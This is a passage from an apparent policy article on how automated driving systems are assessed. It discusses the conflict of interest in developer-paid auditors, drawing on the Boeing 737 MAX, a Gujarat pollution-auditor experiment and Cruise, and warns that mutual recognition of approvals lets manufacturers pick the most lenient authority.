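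The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, described the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, and detection limits for poor visibility would be a sensible next addition.

### Auditors paid by the developer

Developers usually choose and pay their assessors. This gives assessors access to the building, the staff and the source code, but an assessor who fails a client may lose the next contract.

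The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. One of the aircraft's flight-control functions could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and false readings from that sensor led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Delegation was only one of several causes, but a more independent reviewer would have had less reason to accept a design that didn't check the sensor against a second one.

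The best evidence on paying auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

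The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a safety case, because a second person can measure the same chimney. The closest equivalent for sensors is to have a second team recount the missed objects in a random sample of the developer's recordings.

Paid investigators can still produce damaging findings, as Exponent did about Cruise. But Exponent reported after the crash was public and regulators had suspended Cruise's permits, when a mild report would have had little credibility. An assessor who finds the same problem before a launch works under much less scrutiny.

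Regulation No. 185 could add a similar problem between countries. Because participating countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the authority it expects to be easiest. Outside researchers could check that authority's work if it published its safety review, but the Dutch authority sealed its review of Tesla's system. If that became normal practice, researchers would have to repeat the tests to find out whether an approval was justified.
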